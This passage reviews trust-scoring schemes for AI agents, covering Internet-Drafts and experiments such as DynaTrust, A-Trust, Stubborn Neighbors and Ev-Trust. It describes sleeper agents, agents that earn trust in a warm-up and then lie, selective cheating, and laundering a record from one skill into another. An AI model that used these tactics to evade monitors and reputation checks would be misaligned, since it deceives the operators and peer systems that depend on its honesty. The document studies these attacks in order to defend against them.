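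A more serious weakness is that the agent supplies the text for its own scan. The puzzle and a minimum level of variety in the text discourage meaningless samples, but they don't stop a peer from sending only its good work. The cheating peer could submit its replies about single tickets and withhold those about group fares. Even a fair sample might not expose it, because if a scanner measured hallucination density as the share of false fares, the peer would get 0.10, which counts as clean.

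Pelto explicitly treats the scanners as trusted third parties and limits what any one of them can do. Every five minutes, all the scanners rate the same test text, and recipients stop accepting attestations from any scanner whose rating differs from the majority's by more than 0.05. This would catch a scanner that an attacker had crudely altered. But the narrow margin also favours scanners that use the same method, which would share its blind spots. Someone also has to maintain the list of registered scanners, and each scanner's operator sees the text that agents submit.

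### AGTP-TRUST and the credit bureaus

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (AGTP-TRUST; Hood, 2026) models trust scoring on credit rating. Several issuers can score the same agent, each using its own formula, which it may keep secret. Each client decides which issuers to believe. Hood invites credit bureaus such as Experian to become issuers. This would spread the power to score across competing companies, though each would still be a central authority for the clients that rely on it.

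An agent carries its score in its identity document, and the issuer's signature covers both. Scores run from 0 to 1, and newcomers score between 0.40 and 0.60. A separate trust tier shows how well the issuer has verified the agent's identity, so an agent can have a fully verified identity and a score of 0.30, or an unverified identity and a score of 0.85. Issuers can also break the score down into parts, such as behaviour and compliance, so that clients can apply their own weights.

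Every score carries the time of its calculation. Without one, clients must treat the score as missing. Hood recommends these limits on its age:

| Operation | Oldest acceptable score |
|---|---|
| Read-only requests | 24 hours |
| Work with no outside effects | 1 hour |
| Changes to outside systems | 5 minutes |
| Delegation with elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Purchases | 30 seconds |

Hood also advises issuers to refresh the scores of agents that make purchases at least every five minutes. With five-minute updates, a score would be recent enough for a purchase only 10% of the time. Either issuers would have to sign a new identity document for each such agent every 30 seconds, or clients would have to accept older scores. A recent timestamp also doesn't guarantee recent evidence, since an issuer can recalculate a score every minute from last month's data.

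The signature prevents an agent from raising its own score, but an attacker who takes over an issuer can give any of its agents any score. Hood suggests that clients compare several issuers but leaves the method for combining their scores to a later version.

Both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the developer of many internet standards. Neither has been adopted as a standard. Pelto submitted NBTP in April 2026, and it expired on 6 October. NirvanAI, the company behind it, has filed a patent disclosure about the draft with the IETF (2026). Hood's third revision dates from 30 October 2026 and expires in May 2027. Hood calls it an early draft in which the scoring method is still a placeholder.

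### Does a score keep its meaning at another company?

Hood warns that a score based mainly on an issuer's own policies shows whether the issuer trusts the agent, which may not be what the client wants to know. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that the problem is more fundamental. In their example, a personal assistant helps a user rent a flat and hands part of the job to a letting agency's agent. The assistant can attach a number estimating how closely the requested action matches the user's wishes, but the conversation behind the estimate and the norms that shaped it stay with the assistant.

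The agency's agent then has three options:

- It can trust the number, and so accept a judgement made under another company's norms.
- It can make the judgement again, which is expensive and often impossible without the user's original words.
- It can ask for the evidence, which would expose one company's private conversations to another.

Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a score shared without its underlying data is worse than no score if the recipient trusts it naively, because it looks like something the recipient could check. They conjecture that a dynamic trust score can't carry over from one company to another without that data, even in principle.

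Their argument concerns estimates of what a user wants, which nobody can confirm even afterwards. A peer's reliability is often easier to check. Suppose a travel company has compared 100 of a peer's fare quotes with what the airlines charged. Seventy were exact, 25 were off by up to 5%, and five were off by more. If the company accepts errors of up to 5%, the basic Beta rule gives the peer a score of 0.94. A second company that needs exact fares would give it 0.70. A score of 0.94 would mislead the second company, but it could calculate 0.70 itself from the list of quotes and charges.

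Sending evidence therefore solves the problem of different norms when both companies can check the outcome. It also helps when the tasks differ. Chishti and colleagues propose keeping a separate record for each type of task and noting how rigorous each check was. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and another has completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, as judged by experts. The second is the better choice for an audit, although a single combined score would probably favour the first.

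But sharing evidence creates problems that sharing only a score avoids. A list of fares reveals where a company's customers travel. The company could send only the totals (70, 25 and 5), but the recipient couldn't verify them. A zero-knowledge proof might show that the totals match signed records, but the sender could still leave some records out. When the quality of work is a matter of judgement, as with a research report, the evidence may be the private conversation, in which case Bhatia and Neuman's objection applies in full.

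Bhatia and Neuman advise a system that can't assess an outside score to refuse to act on it. If the score measures a peer's reliability, a less drastic option is to treat it as weak evidence. The second company could count the reported 0.94 as if it came from only two look-ups. If the peer then got seven of its first ten fares exactly right, its score would be 0.74. If the company had given the report the full weight of 100 look-ups, the score would still be 0.92.

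## How well do scores hold off adversarial peers in experiments?

Four recent studies used language models to test whether trust scores would stop an attacker. In the first, the attacker sends harmful instructions to fellow programming agents, and in the second it tampers with messages. In the third it argues for a wrong answer until the others give in, and in the fourth it sells bad work.

### Harmful instructions in a coding team

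DynaTrust, the defence against sleeper agents by Li and colleagues, checks every instruction that one agent sends another:

1. A fast auditor, which is a small language model with a safety prompt, screens the instruction. If it is confident that the instruction is harmless, the instruction goes through.
2. A jury judges the rest. DynaTrust picks jurors whose roles suit the subject and whose trust scores are high enough. Each juror rates the risk from 0 to 1 and states its confidence.
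3. A rating above 0.85 counts as a vote to block. DynaTrust weights each vote by the juror's trust multiplied by its confidence.
4. The verdict changes the sender's trust score. If the score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts the agent's connections and puts a copy in its place, with the same role but an empty memory.

Suppose three jurors rate an instruction at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30. Their trust scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and their confidence is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. Only the first rating exceeds 0.85, so the weighted share of votes to block is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.40 + 0.54), or 0.46. The second juror's rating of 0.80 has the same effect as a rating of zero.

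Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of agents that write software together. They used four multi-agent frameworks (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev) and five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They mixed in five ordinary programming tasks from HumanEval, a benchmark with unit tests, for every harmful request from AdvBench. Some of the coding agents were sleepers. Once triggered, they sent harmful instructions or code that another model had written from an AdvBench request.

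DynaTrust had an average defence success rate of 92.4%, compared with 48.7% for AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction without using the agent's history. The difference is 43.7 percentage points, or a relative improvement of about 90%, but the abstract gives an improvement of 41.7%, which is probably a mistake or left over from an earlier draft. Li and colleagues claim a rate above 86% in every setting, although their results include one of 85.4%.

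The defence success rate leaves out attacks that the underlying model refuses, which are about 7% of the total. This fairly isolates DynaTrust's contribution, but the definition leaves the denominator unclear. With GPT-4o mini in ChatDev, DynaTrust's success rate was 98.4% and the model refused 7.9% of attacks. These add up to more than 100%, so the success rate must be a share of the attacks that the model didn't refuse. On that reading, DynaTrust and the models together stopped about 93% of all attacks.

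### What does a memory of past conduct add?

Li and colleagues also ran DynaTrust with parts missing. These are the averages over all 20 combinations of framework and model:

| Version | Defence success rate | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast auditor alone | 7% | 1% |
| Jury alone | 41% | 15% |
| Everything except trust updates | 80% | 7% |
| Full system | 92% | 2% |

In the last two rows, which matter most for trust scores, updating the scores raised the defence success rate by 12 points and cut false alarms by about two-thirds. Remembering past conduct therefore seems to reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, which changing the threshold alone can't do.

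The increase from 41% to 80% is harder to explain. In Li and colleagues' pipeline, the auditor mainly filters the instructions that reach the jury, and it stopped only 7% of attacks on its own. Putting it in front of the jury shouldn't nearly double the number of attacks stopped. Isolating agents may account for the rest, but it is unclear how the system selects agents to isolate when trust scores don't change.

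A separate comparison shows the value of a gradual response. Li and colleagues tested a "zero-trust" rule that isolates an agent after a single failed check:

| Defence | Defence success rate | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Compared with immediate isolation, waiting for more evidence before isolating an agent let slightly more attacks succeed, lowering security by 2.4 points, but raised the team's task completion by 18.4 points.

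In the 100-turn case study, the system did not replace the sleeper agent until turn 69, so for most of the run the team depended on the auditor and jury to catch each attack. After the replacement, the system blocked another attack at turn 89.

### Reading trust from a model's attention

DynaTrust uses language models to judge messages. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead examines a model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its attention heads assigns every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token affects the next step. The study uses Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

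Their method, A-Trust, works as follows:

1. The model reads the task followed by the message. For each head in each layer, A-Trust records the weights that link the final token to every token of the message.
2. It takes the geometric mean of those weights, then averages the results for each head position over the 32 layers. This gives 32 numbers per message.
3. Six logistic regressions, which are simple formulas that turn numbers into a probability, estimate how likely the message is to have each of six faults. The faults are factual errors, bad logic, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor language.

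He et al. fitted the formulas to more than 20,000 messages, each with at most one fault. Faulty messages tended to get higher attention weights than sound ones. Different faults activated different heads; for instance, one head stood out for irrelevant messages and another for unclear ones.

A client could use A-Trust on a peer at another company, because it can run its own model to read the peer's messages. He and colleagues showed this by using the small Llama model to check messages from agents running GPT-4o. A-Trust took an average of 0.41 seconds per message, compared with 11.7 seconds for asking a model to rate the same six qualities.

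A-Trust is weakest at detecting factual errors. With the thresholds that He and colleagues chose, it caught 99% of irrelevant messages and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. It caught 91% of factual errors but also flagged 33% of messages that had none. The full system therefore sends doubtful cases to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checks them with Google Search. Checking the $412 fare would depend on this search, which would help only if the true price was online.

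### When three of four agents are compromised

He and colleagues built a trust management system around A-Trust. The system blocks any message with a fault score above its threshold. They tested it on physics questions, maths, general reasoning and programming. It caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages across these tasks, while asking a model to rate the messages caught 50% to 68%.

One experiment on the physics questions increased the number of compromised agents in a group of four. The table covers two of the attacks. In the first, the attacker intercepts messages and rewrites them so that the group refuses to answer. In the second, the attacker injects false information.

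| Compromised agents | Refusals, no defence | Refusals, with A-Trust | Wrong answers, no defence | Wrong answers, with A-Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 94.6% | 23.5% | 63.9% | 46.8% |
| 2 of 4 | 96.3% | 26.1% | 67.3% | 48.6% |
| 3 of 4 | 97.2% | 28.4% | 69.8% | 49.1% |

The defence weakened only slightly when most of the group was hostile. A vote among the agents would probably have failed, but A-Trust judges each message separately, so attackers can't win by outnumbering the other agents. The error rates look high partly because the group got about 40% of these questions wrong even without an attack.

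He and colleagues also kept a record for each agent and removed any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. This found every malicious agent and removed no honest ones. It cut the interception attack's success rate to 2.5% or less but made little difference to the other three attacks, where the message filter had already brought the error rate close to what it was without an attack.

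The perfect detection rate depends on attackers misbehaving all the time. Suppose a peer lies in half its messages, and the filter catches 85% of the lies and wrongly flags 8% of the honest messages. About 47% of its messages would be flagged, and that share would almost never reach 80% over 20 queries. The cheating fare peer, which lies only about group bookings, would have about 16% flagged. He et al. argue that their records would expose an agent that behaves well before it attacks, but they did not test this case.

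### How one persistent agent sways a group

A wrong answer can also spread by persuasion. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to explain how people in a group change their opinions. In each round, an agent's belief changes to

b′ = γs + (1 − γ)(αb + (1 − α)Σwⱼbⱼ)

Here b is the agent's current belief in some answer, b′ is its next belief, and s is its belief before the discussion. The other agents' beliefs are bⱼ, and the agent gives each one a weight wⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1. The constant γ sets how strongly the agent holds to its initial belief, and α sets how slowly it moves from its current one.

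Suppose six agents all read one another's messages. Five are honest and start with no belief in a false answer, and the sixth always insists on it. If α is 0.5, the honest agents' belief in the false answer develops like this:

| Weight on the attacker | After 10 rounds, γ = 0 | Eventually, γ = 0 | Eventually, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the same as everyone else) | 0.65 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.17 |
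| 0.05 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.09 |

If the honest agents don't hold to their first opinions at all, the attacker eventually convinces them completely, however little they trust it. A lower trust weight only delays this. If the honest agents hold to their first opinions somewhat, they settle on a compromise, and a lower weight permanently limits the damage.

Language models don't calculate their beliefs with this equation, so Abedini and colleagues tested how well it describes those beliefs. Using six models, they had groups of agents discuss 100 multiple-choice questions about common sense and 100 about choosing software tools, for ten rounds. The equation accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs. When fitted only to the earlier rounds, it still predicted the last three fairly well.

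One agent in each group had orders to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. Abedini and colleagues took the questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker. They then measured how many of the honest agents began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. In groups of six, the result depended heavily on the attacker's position:

- With the attacker at the hub of a star, where the other agents hear only from the hub, 65% of honest agents switched to a wrong answer.
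- When every agent heard every other, 33% did.
- With the attacker at the edge of a star, 24% did.

The hub result shows a limit of trust weights. If an agent hears from only one peer, that peer gets all the weight. Many agent systems have this structure, with an orchestrator in the middle. Larger groups were generally harder to sway, but adding honest agents helped least when the attacker was at the hub.

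### An attacker that earns trust first

Abedini and colleagues then gave the agents trust weights. The system's owner asks questions with known answers, scores each agent on the answer it gives before the discussion starts, and prints the resulting weight beside the agent's messages. The prompt tells the other agents to add up the weights behind each option and follow the most trusted side. They tried three versions:

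- Warm-up: each agent answers ten test questions, and its weight is the square of its accuracy. An agent with eight right answers gets 0.64. The weight never changes afterwards.
- Spot checks: every weight starts at 0.5, and the owner updates it on a random 20% of the real questions.
- Both: the weights start from the warm-up and then change with the spot checks.

They also tested an attacker that knows when the warm-up takes place, answers those ten questions correctly and starts lying afterwards. The table shows the share of honest agents that the attacker misled:

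| Model | No trust weights | Warm-up, ordinary attacker | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Both, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

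The warm-up cut the average attack success rate by about two-thirds when the attacker lied from the start, but more than tripled it when the attacker was adaptive. An attacker that gets all ten questions right has a weight of 1, higher than that of any honest agent that makes a mistake. The prompt then instructs the honest agents to follow the attacker. GPT-OSS 120B, the hardest model to mislead without trust weights, became the easiest.

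Spot checks repaired much of this damage, but the results in the last column are no better on average than those without trust weights, and three of the five models did worse. Abedini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that continuous updates eventually expose the attacker. Spot checks without a warm-up would give the attacker no early reputation to exploit. They lowered the ordinary attacker's average success to 0.12, although they raised it from 0.10 to 0.16 for MiniMax M2.5. Abedini and colleagues didn't test spot checks alone against the adaptive attacker.

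The adaptive attacker knows exactly which questions count, which a real attacker might not. But it is also crude, because it lies about everything once the warm-up ends. Abedini and colleagues mention a subtler attacker that targets only certain decisions, as the cheating fare peer does, but leave it for later work.

### Fraud in a simulated market

An attacker in a market may care more about profit than about winning an argument. *Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which requestors pay providers for answers. A provider can do good work, do low-effort work, take the money and return nothing useful, or refuse the job. Each side scores the other by combining its own experience with reports from peers it trusts.

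The part based on experience uses two measurements of a reply:

- S is how close the reply is in meaning to the request. It drops to zero if the reply breaks an explicit rule, such as a required format.
- D is how far the reply is from the average of the provider's earlier replies.

Bayes' rule then turns the old trust T into

T′ = pT/(pT + q(1 − T))

where p = (1 − e^(−kS))e^(−λD) and q = e^(−kS)(1 − e^(−λD)). The constants k and λ set how sensitive the score is to each measurement. With both at 2, a relevant and consistent reply (S = 0.8, D = 0.1) raises trust from 0.50 to 0.95 in one step. If the provider gives an equally relevant reply on an unfamiliar subject, so that D is 1, its trust falls to 0.38. The formula therefore penalises honest providers for taking on varied work. It would also give the $412 fare a good score, because the reply answers the question in the right format and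 resembles the provider's other quotes.

Agents in this market choose their conduct by estimating what they will earn, including the future work that a good score brings. Wang and colleagues show that honest providers can hold out against a few cheats if

αrΔΨ > c − δ

Honest work is more profitable than cheating when αrΔΨ > c − δ. The left side is the future value of trust, where α is the weight providers give to future income, r is the payment for trusted providers, and ΔΨ is the increase in the chance of being chosen that a high score brings. The right side is what a provider saves by cheating, which is the cost c of good work minus the expected penalty δ. If r is $15, c is $5, δ is $1, and a good score raises the chance of being chosen by 0.4, α must exceed 0.67. If noisy scores halve that increase, α must exceed 1.33. Noisy scores can therefore make honesty unprofitable even when the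 penalty stays the same.

The simulation began with 100 agents, ran for 100 rounds and used GPT-5 Nano for the agents' decisions. New agents joined in every round, and inactive ones left. There were seven types:

- Requestors were honest, gave reversed ratings, or chose and rated at random.
- Providers were honest, started well and then turned to fraud, did cheap work, or varied at random.

Wang and colleagues compared Ev-Trust with EigenTrust, the Beta reputation system and ICFP, a scheme that uses payments to encourage truthful ratings. Each transaction has one requestor and one provider, so the shares for the bad types on each side can be added up:

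| Method | Transactions with a bad requestor | Transactions with a bad provider | Good work, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrust | 46.6% | 31.2% | 78% to 85% |
| Beta reputation system | 49.9% | 38.6% | 57% to 59% |
| ICFP | 23.4% | 46.1% | 82% to 69% |
| Ev-Trust | 13.5% | 34.2% | 79% to 98% |

Ev-Trust was very effective against bad requestors, especially those that reversed their ratings. It didn't exclude bad providers any better than EigenTrust did. Good work still rose to 98% of all services, which means many initially bad providers must have started doing good work. This fits the design's aim of rewarding honesty.

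The comparison has some weaknesses. The four methods started with different shares of good work, ranging from 57% to 82%. The Beta system and ICFP score only providers, so they cannot exclude a bad requestor. The choice of model also made little difference, as the market completed 90.5% of tasks with GPT-4 and 89.8% with the much weaker Llama 3 8B. This suggests that the results come mainly from the payments and the assigned types, and that they are weak evidence of how language models would behave if they were free to invent their own frauds.

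### What the test designs leave out

The four studies make different assumptions about the attacker, about what the scorer knows and about who controls the agents.

| Study | Does the attacker adapt to the score? | How does the scorer recognise bad conduct? | Who controls the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaTrust | No | Language models judge whether the text is harmful | One system that sees every instruction |
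| A-Trust | No | Formulas fitted to labelled examples, and web search for facts | One monitor that sees every message |
| Stubborn Neighbors | Yes, in one test | Questions with known answers | One owner that sets every weight |
| Ev-Trust | Partly | Relevance, consistency and a model's rating | Each agent, within one simulation |

Only Abedini and colleagues tested an attacker that plans around the scoring method, and it did far more damage than their ordinary attacker. Ev-Trust's fraudulent providers come closest, since they start honestly and sometimes return to good work to regain trust, but they follow an assigned pattern and don't look for weaknesses in the formula. DynaTrust and A-Trust therefore achieved their high success rates against attackers that ignore the defence.

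The AdvBench attacks in the DynaTrust study also ask for things like malware, which a reader can recognise as dangerous without knowing anything else about the task. Spotting a false fare takes more knowledge of the task. The defence success rate of 92.4% is therefore good evidence that DynaTrust can stop openly harmful instructions, but it gives little reason to expect the same result with plausible wrong answers. Abedini and colleagues did test plausible wrong answers, and their scorer needed questions with known answers to tell who was lying.

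Attacks were also common in DynaTrust's tests, at one in six items. With that mix, a false positive rate of 2.2% means about one alarm in nine is false. If only one instruction in 1,000 were an attack, the same detection and false positive rates would produce about 24 false alarms for every real one.

None of the studies used agents run by independent organisations, so a client could adopt only some of the defences. The travel agent could run A-Trust's filter on incoming messages or keep Ev-Trust's scores for itself. It couldn't replace another company's agent with a clean copy, as DynaTrust does, or set the weights that other companies' agents give one another.

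## Can a score tell a mistaken peer from a malicious one?

The travel agent's three example peers were a reliable one, one that hallucinates and one that cheats on group bookings. Suppose it scores them with the Beta rule from Nipu and colleagues, which multiplies the weight of each failure by a penalty ω. The formula for the long-run score gives these results:

| Peer | Right | Settled score, ω = 3 | Settled score, ω = 10 | Expected cost of 100 look-ups |
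|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 98% | 0.94 | 0.83 | $118 |
| Cheating | 90% | 0.75 | 0.47 | $5,000 |
| Hallucinating | 70% | 0.44 | 0.19 | $1,770 |

With ω = 3 and a threshold of 0.5, the travel agent would drop the honest peer that hallucinates and keep the cheating peer, which does more damage. With ω = 10, it would drop both.

### Why a larger penalty can't reverse the order

Nipu and colleagues prove that the settled score always rises with the success rate ρ. Rewriting their formula as odds shows why the penalty makes no difference to the ranking:

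T*/(1 − T*) = (1/ω) × ρ/(1 − ρ)

The last term is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which is 49 for the reliable peer, 9 for the cheating peer and 2.3 for the hallucinating peer. The penalty divides all three by the same number, so their order does not change.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* shows what this means for a system with a threshold. By default, an agent starts with a reputation of 2/3 and counts as suspicious if it falls below that. If a false report counts k times as much as a valid one, an agent with a constant error rate stays above the threshold in the long run only if that rate is below 1/(2k + 1). Applied to the three fare peers, the rule gives:

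| Penalty | Error rate must be below | Peers that stay |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 33% | All three |
| k = 3 | 14% | Reliable and cheating |
| k = 5 | 9% | Reliable |
| Rises with each false report | No error rate above zero is low enough | None |

No setting removes the cheating peer before the hallucinating one. A client with a good alternative can drop both, but a client that has to choose between them will choose the cheating one.

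### Weighting failures by harm

The order does change if the score measures damage. With each group booking again counted as 50 single tickets, the settled scores for ω = 3 become 0.94 for the reliable peer, 0.44 for the hallucinating peer and 0.06 for the cheating peer.

The drawback is that a few large bookings then dominate the score. With a forgetting factor of 0.985, one wrong group fare would lower the reliable peer's score from 0.94 to about 0.69. The peer would make such a mistake about once in 500 look-ups.

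DynaTrust gives extra weight to critical types of task, but this would be too coarse for a fare service, where a single ticket and a group booking are the same type of task. Li and colleagues also designed DynaTrust to tolerate occasional hallucinations instead of isolating an agent immediately. But a rule that tolerates an occasional mistaken fare also tolerates an occasional deliberately false one, unless something else distinguishes the two.

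### Competence and conduct

Some designs deliberately use one score for both mistakes and attacks. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists hallucination alongside prompt injection as a malicious behaviour. Its reputation score combines an agent's completion rate, timeliness, resource contributions and consistency of records, and applies both to agents that hallucinate and to agents that set out to disrupt the group. A separate detector in the paper beat two earlier methods on six types of attack, but none of the six involved an honest agent making mistakes. The results therefore can't show how often the system would treat such an agent as an attacker.

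Nipu and colleagues' layered trust method keeps separate scores for reliable statements and good behaviour. It assumes each layer has a check that gives a noisy but informative signal. This assumption is hard to meet for a false fare, because checking it against the airline's price shows only that the fare was wrong. The reliability score falls by the same amount whether the peer made a mistake or lied.

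Records of tool use could help distinguish a mistaken peer from a malicious one. One way Hu and colleagues settle disputes is by comparing an agent's reply with the output of its tools. If the peer quoted $412, the records would show whether it faithfully reported the database's price or changed it from $389. However, the peer supplies these records itself, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a signature can't guarantee that the data is true.

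A client without access to those records can still check which look-ups the peer got wrong. Suppose a peer has made three errors in 100 look-ups, all of them among the ten for group bookings. Random errors would fall this way only about 0.07% of the time. This is strong evidence that something differs between the two kinds of booking, though group fares may just be harder to calculate. The client could test this by asking for the same group fare when no purchase seems likely. An incompetent peer would probably get it wrong again, while a cheating peer might answer correctly, unless it recognised the test.

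Whether a peer is mistaken or malicious hardly matters for the next group booking, since the client should avoid it either way, but it matters more for what the client does afterwards. The client can catch random errors fairly easily by asking again or consulting another peer, but a malicious peer can change its behaviour when the checks change.

### One score for each skill

A separate score for group bookings would also expose the cheating peer, which gets all of them wrong. The difficulty is that a client sees few group bookings. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study how much evidence a client should borrow from related skills when it has little on the one it needs. With two kinds of booking, their rule for the group-booking score is:

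T = (g + βs)/(G + βS)

The peer got g of its G group bookings right, and s of its S single tickets. The borrowing strength β ranges from 0, which treats the two skills separately, to 1, which pools them.

In simulations with 12 agents and four skills, Xia and Wang measured regret, the average gap in ability between the agent chosen for a skill and the best one available. Borrowing evidence from other skills helped when the agents differed a lot, there was little evidence on each skill, and agents good at one skill tended to be good at others. With very different agents and one observation per skill, regret was 0.107 with borrowing and 0.176 with separate scores. With plenty of evidence, separate scores did about as well. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing by a fixed amount made the choices slightly worse.

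A β of about 0.1 gave nearly all the benefit. Higher values mainly helped attackers, who could use a good record in one skill to win work in another.

Xia and Wang then analysed published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The best of the 14 agents overall had an average score of 0.743. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this by 0.041, to 0.784. But they chose the agents and measured the gain on the same runs, so the gain couldn't have been negative and may be partly luck. The gain was larger (0.059 to 0.089) in three subsets with about 10 runs per agent and app, and only 0.010 in a harder set with about 48. Xia and Wang attribute the difference to how strongly the skills were correlated, but luck would also produce larger gains when there are fewer runs.

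### Borrowed trust and the laundering attack

Borrowing has a serious flaw when a peer is new. If the peer has no group bookings on record, g and G are both zero, β cancels, and the group-booking score is s/S. The cheating peer could therefore get a perfect group-booking score by answering one single-ticket request correctly.

Xia and Wang call this laundering and tested it on AppWorld data. Their attacker had a perfect record with a note-taking app and no ability with the phone app. The system sent it all the phone tasks, and regret on those tasks rose from 0 to 0.94. Lowering β helps only if it reaches zero. Limiting how much evidence the attacker can collect doesn't help, because one success is enough. Signed records don't help either, because the successes are real.

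The solution is to stop borrowing for any agent with no direct evidence on the skill. This cut the attacker's regret back to 0. An attacker could get round the rule by attempting one phone task and failing, but it then needed 64 successes with the note-taking app to win phone tasks again. After two or more failures, 64 successes weren't enough.

This protection works less well against a peer that can do the work but chooses not to. The cheating peer could quote one group fare correctly, which would satisfy the rule and restore its perfect score. If β = 0.1 and the peer has 90 correct single tickets on record, its first false group fare would then lower its score only to 0.91. Its score would fall below 0.70, the hallucinating peer's level, only after five false group fares, which would cost the client $2,500 at $500 each.

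The method also needs outcomes that a program can check. Xia and Wang exclude work such as summaries and translations, where the evidence would be somebody's opinion.

### How well do models read a peer's history?

The rules so far calculate a score from recorded outcomes. A client could instead show a language model how its peers have answered before and let the model decide whom to believe. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found that small models trained in the ordinary way made little use of such a history. When the peer that had always been right gave a wrong answer and the other peer gave the right one, the models' accuracy usually changed little, because they were judging the current answers and largely ignoring who gave them.

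Their method makes the model consider the history separately:

1. The model reads only the past questions and the peers' answers, then writes a profile of how reliable each peer has been. In one version it also names the most reliable peer.
2. The model receives the profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, and gives its own answer.

The history doesn't show which answers were correct, so the model has to work that out, which is probably why the results depended so much on the difficulty of the questions. The main test had four peers, one always right and three always wrong, and a history of five questions, so guessing would identify the reliable peer 25% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, most models identified it more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the larger models did so 85% to 92.5% of the time, but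 two small Qwen models did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time.

Training helped the small models, provided it kept the two steps apart. Zhou and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths questions with two peers, one of them always right:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One step, rewarded for a right answer | 73.0% |
| One step, also rewarded for naming the reliable peer | 62.2% |
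| Two steps, rewarded for a right answer | 75.7% |
| Two steps, also rewarded for naming the reliable peer | 81.1% |

In the one-step version, the model could earn the extra reward by using clues in the current answers, so it learned less about the history. The two-step version hid those answers until the model had named a peer.

The main experiments used small test sets, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA. The peers were also much easier to tell apart than the fare peers, because each was either always right or always wrong. Such a history doesn't show whether a wrong answer was a mistake or a lie.

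Better use of history also made some models easier to mislead. When the trusted peer started giving wrong answers and the other peers started giving correct ones, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 96.7% to 46.7%. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, which suggests that it checked the trusted peer's answer against its own knowledge.

### A saboteur among hard bargainers

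*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* comes closer to testing whether agents can recognise bad intent. Five agents negotiate over a project, and a deal needs four votes. One agent secretly wants no deal. One or two of the others are honest hard bargainers, which hold out for more than the minimum they would accept. Both kinds reject reasonable offers, so a single rejection doesn't show which kind an agent is.

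The agents played 20 games in a row and updated their trust scores after each one. In the setting with two hard bargainers, they ranked the saboteur below every honest agent in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. The Beta method was the most consistent across models, but it gave the saboteur a score of 0.42 to 0.51, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 for honest agents. A client with a threshold of 0.4 would therefore have kept the saboteur even though it ranked last.

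Identifying the saboteur didn't by itself produce significantly more deals. These are the results for Grok 4.1 Fast with the Beta method and one hard bargainer:

| What the honest agents received | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Scores without advice | 35.5% |
| Advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Advice, with random scores | 55.5% |
| Advice, with the scores that agents had formed without it | 66.0% |
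| Advice, with scores formed under it | 68.5% |

The advice explained how to use trust when making and voting on proposals. The fifth row matters most because its agents had the same scores as those in the second row but reached a deal almost twice as often. The paper uses the term "trust–agreement gap" for the deals lost by using trust badly. Random scores did not help significantly, so the advice depended on accurate scores.

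In many of the failures, an honest hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected the deal, which was just enough to block it. The hard bargainer usually knew which agent was the saboteur but almost never realised that this made its own vote decisive.

The gap varied in size. With two hard bargainers, advice on using the same scores raised Grok's rate by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok but often didn't use its trust scores when voting, and advice made no significant difference with two hard bargainers. A client therefore has to test both whether a score is accurate and how its agent uses it. The saboteur opposed every deal, which made it easier to identify than an occasional cheat would be.

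### When peers share a model

If the travel agent can't verify a fare, it might ask two peers and compare their answers. This works well only if the peers make different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found a related problem when two Gemini models gained little from a reliable peer that was also a Gemini model, probably because it had much the same information.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. Across 349 models on another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often, and so did more accurate models.

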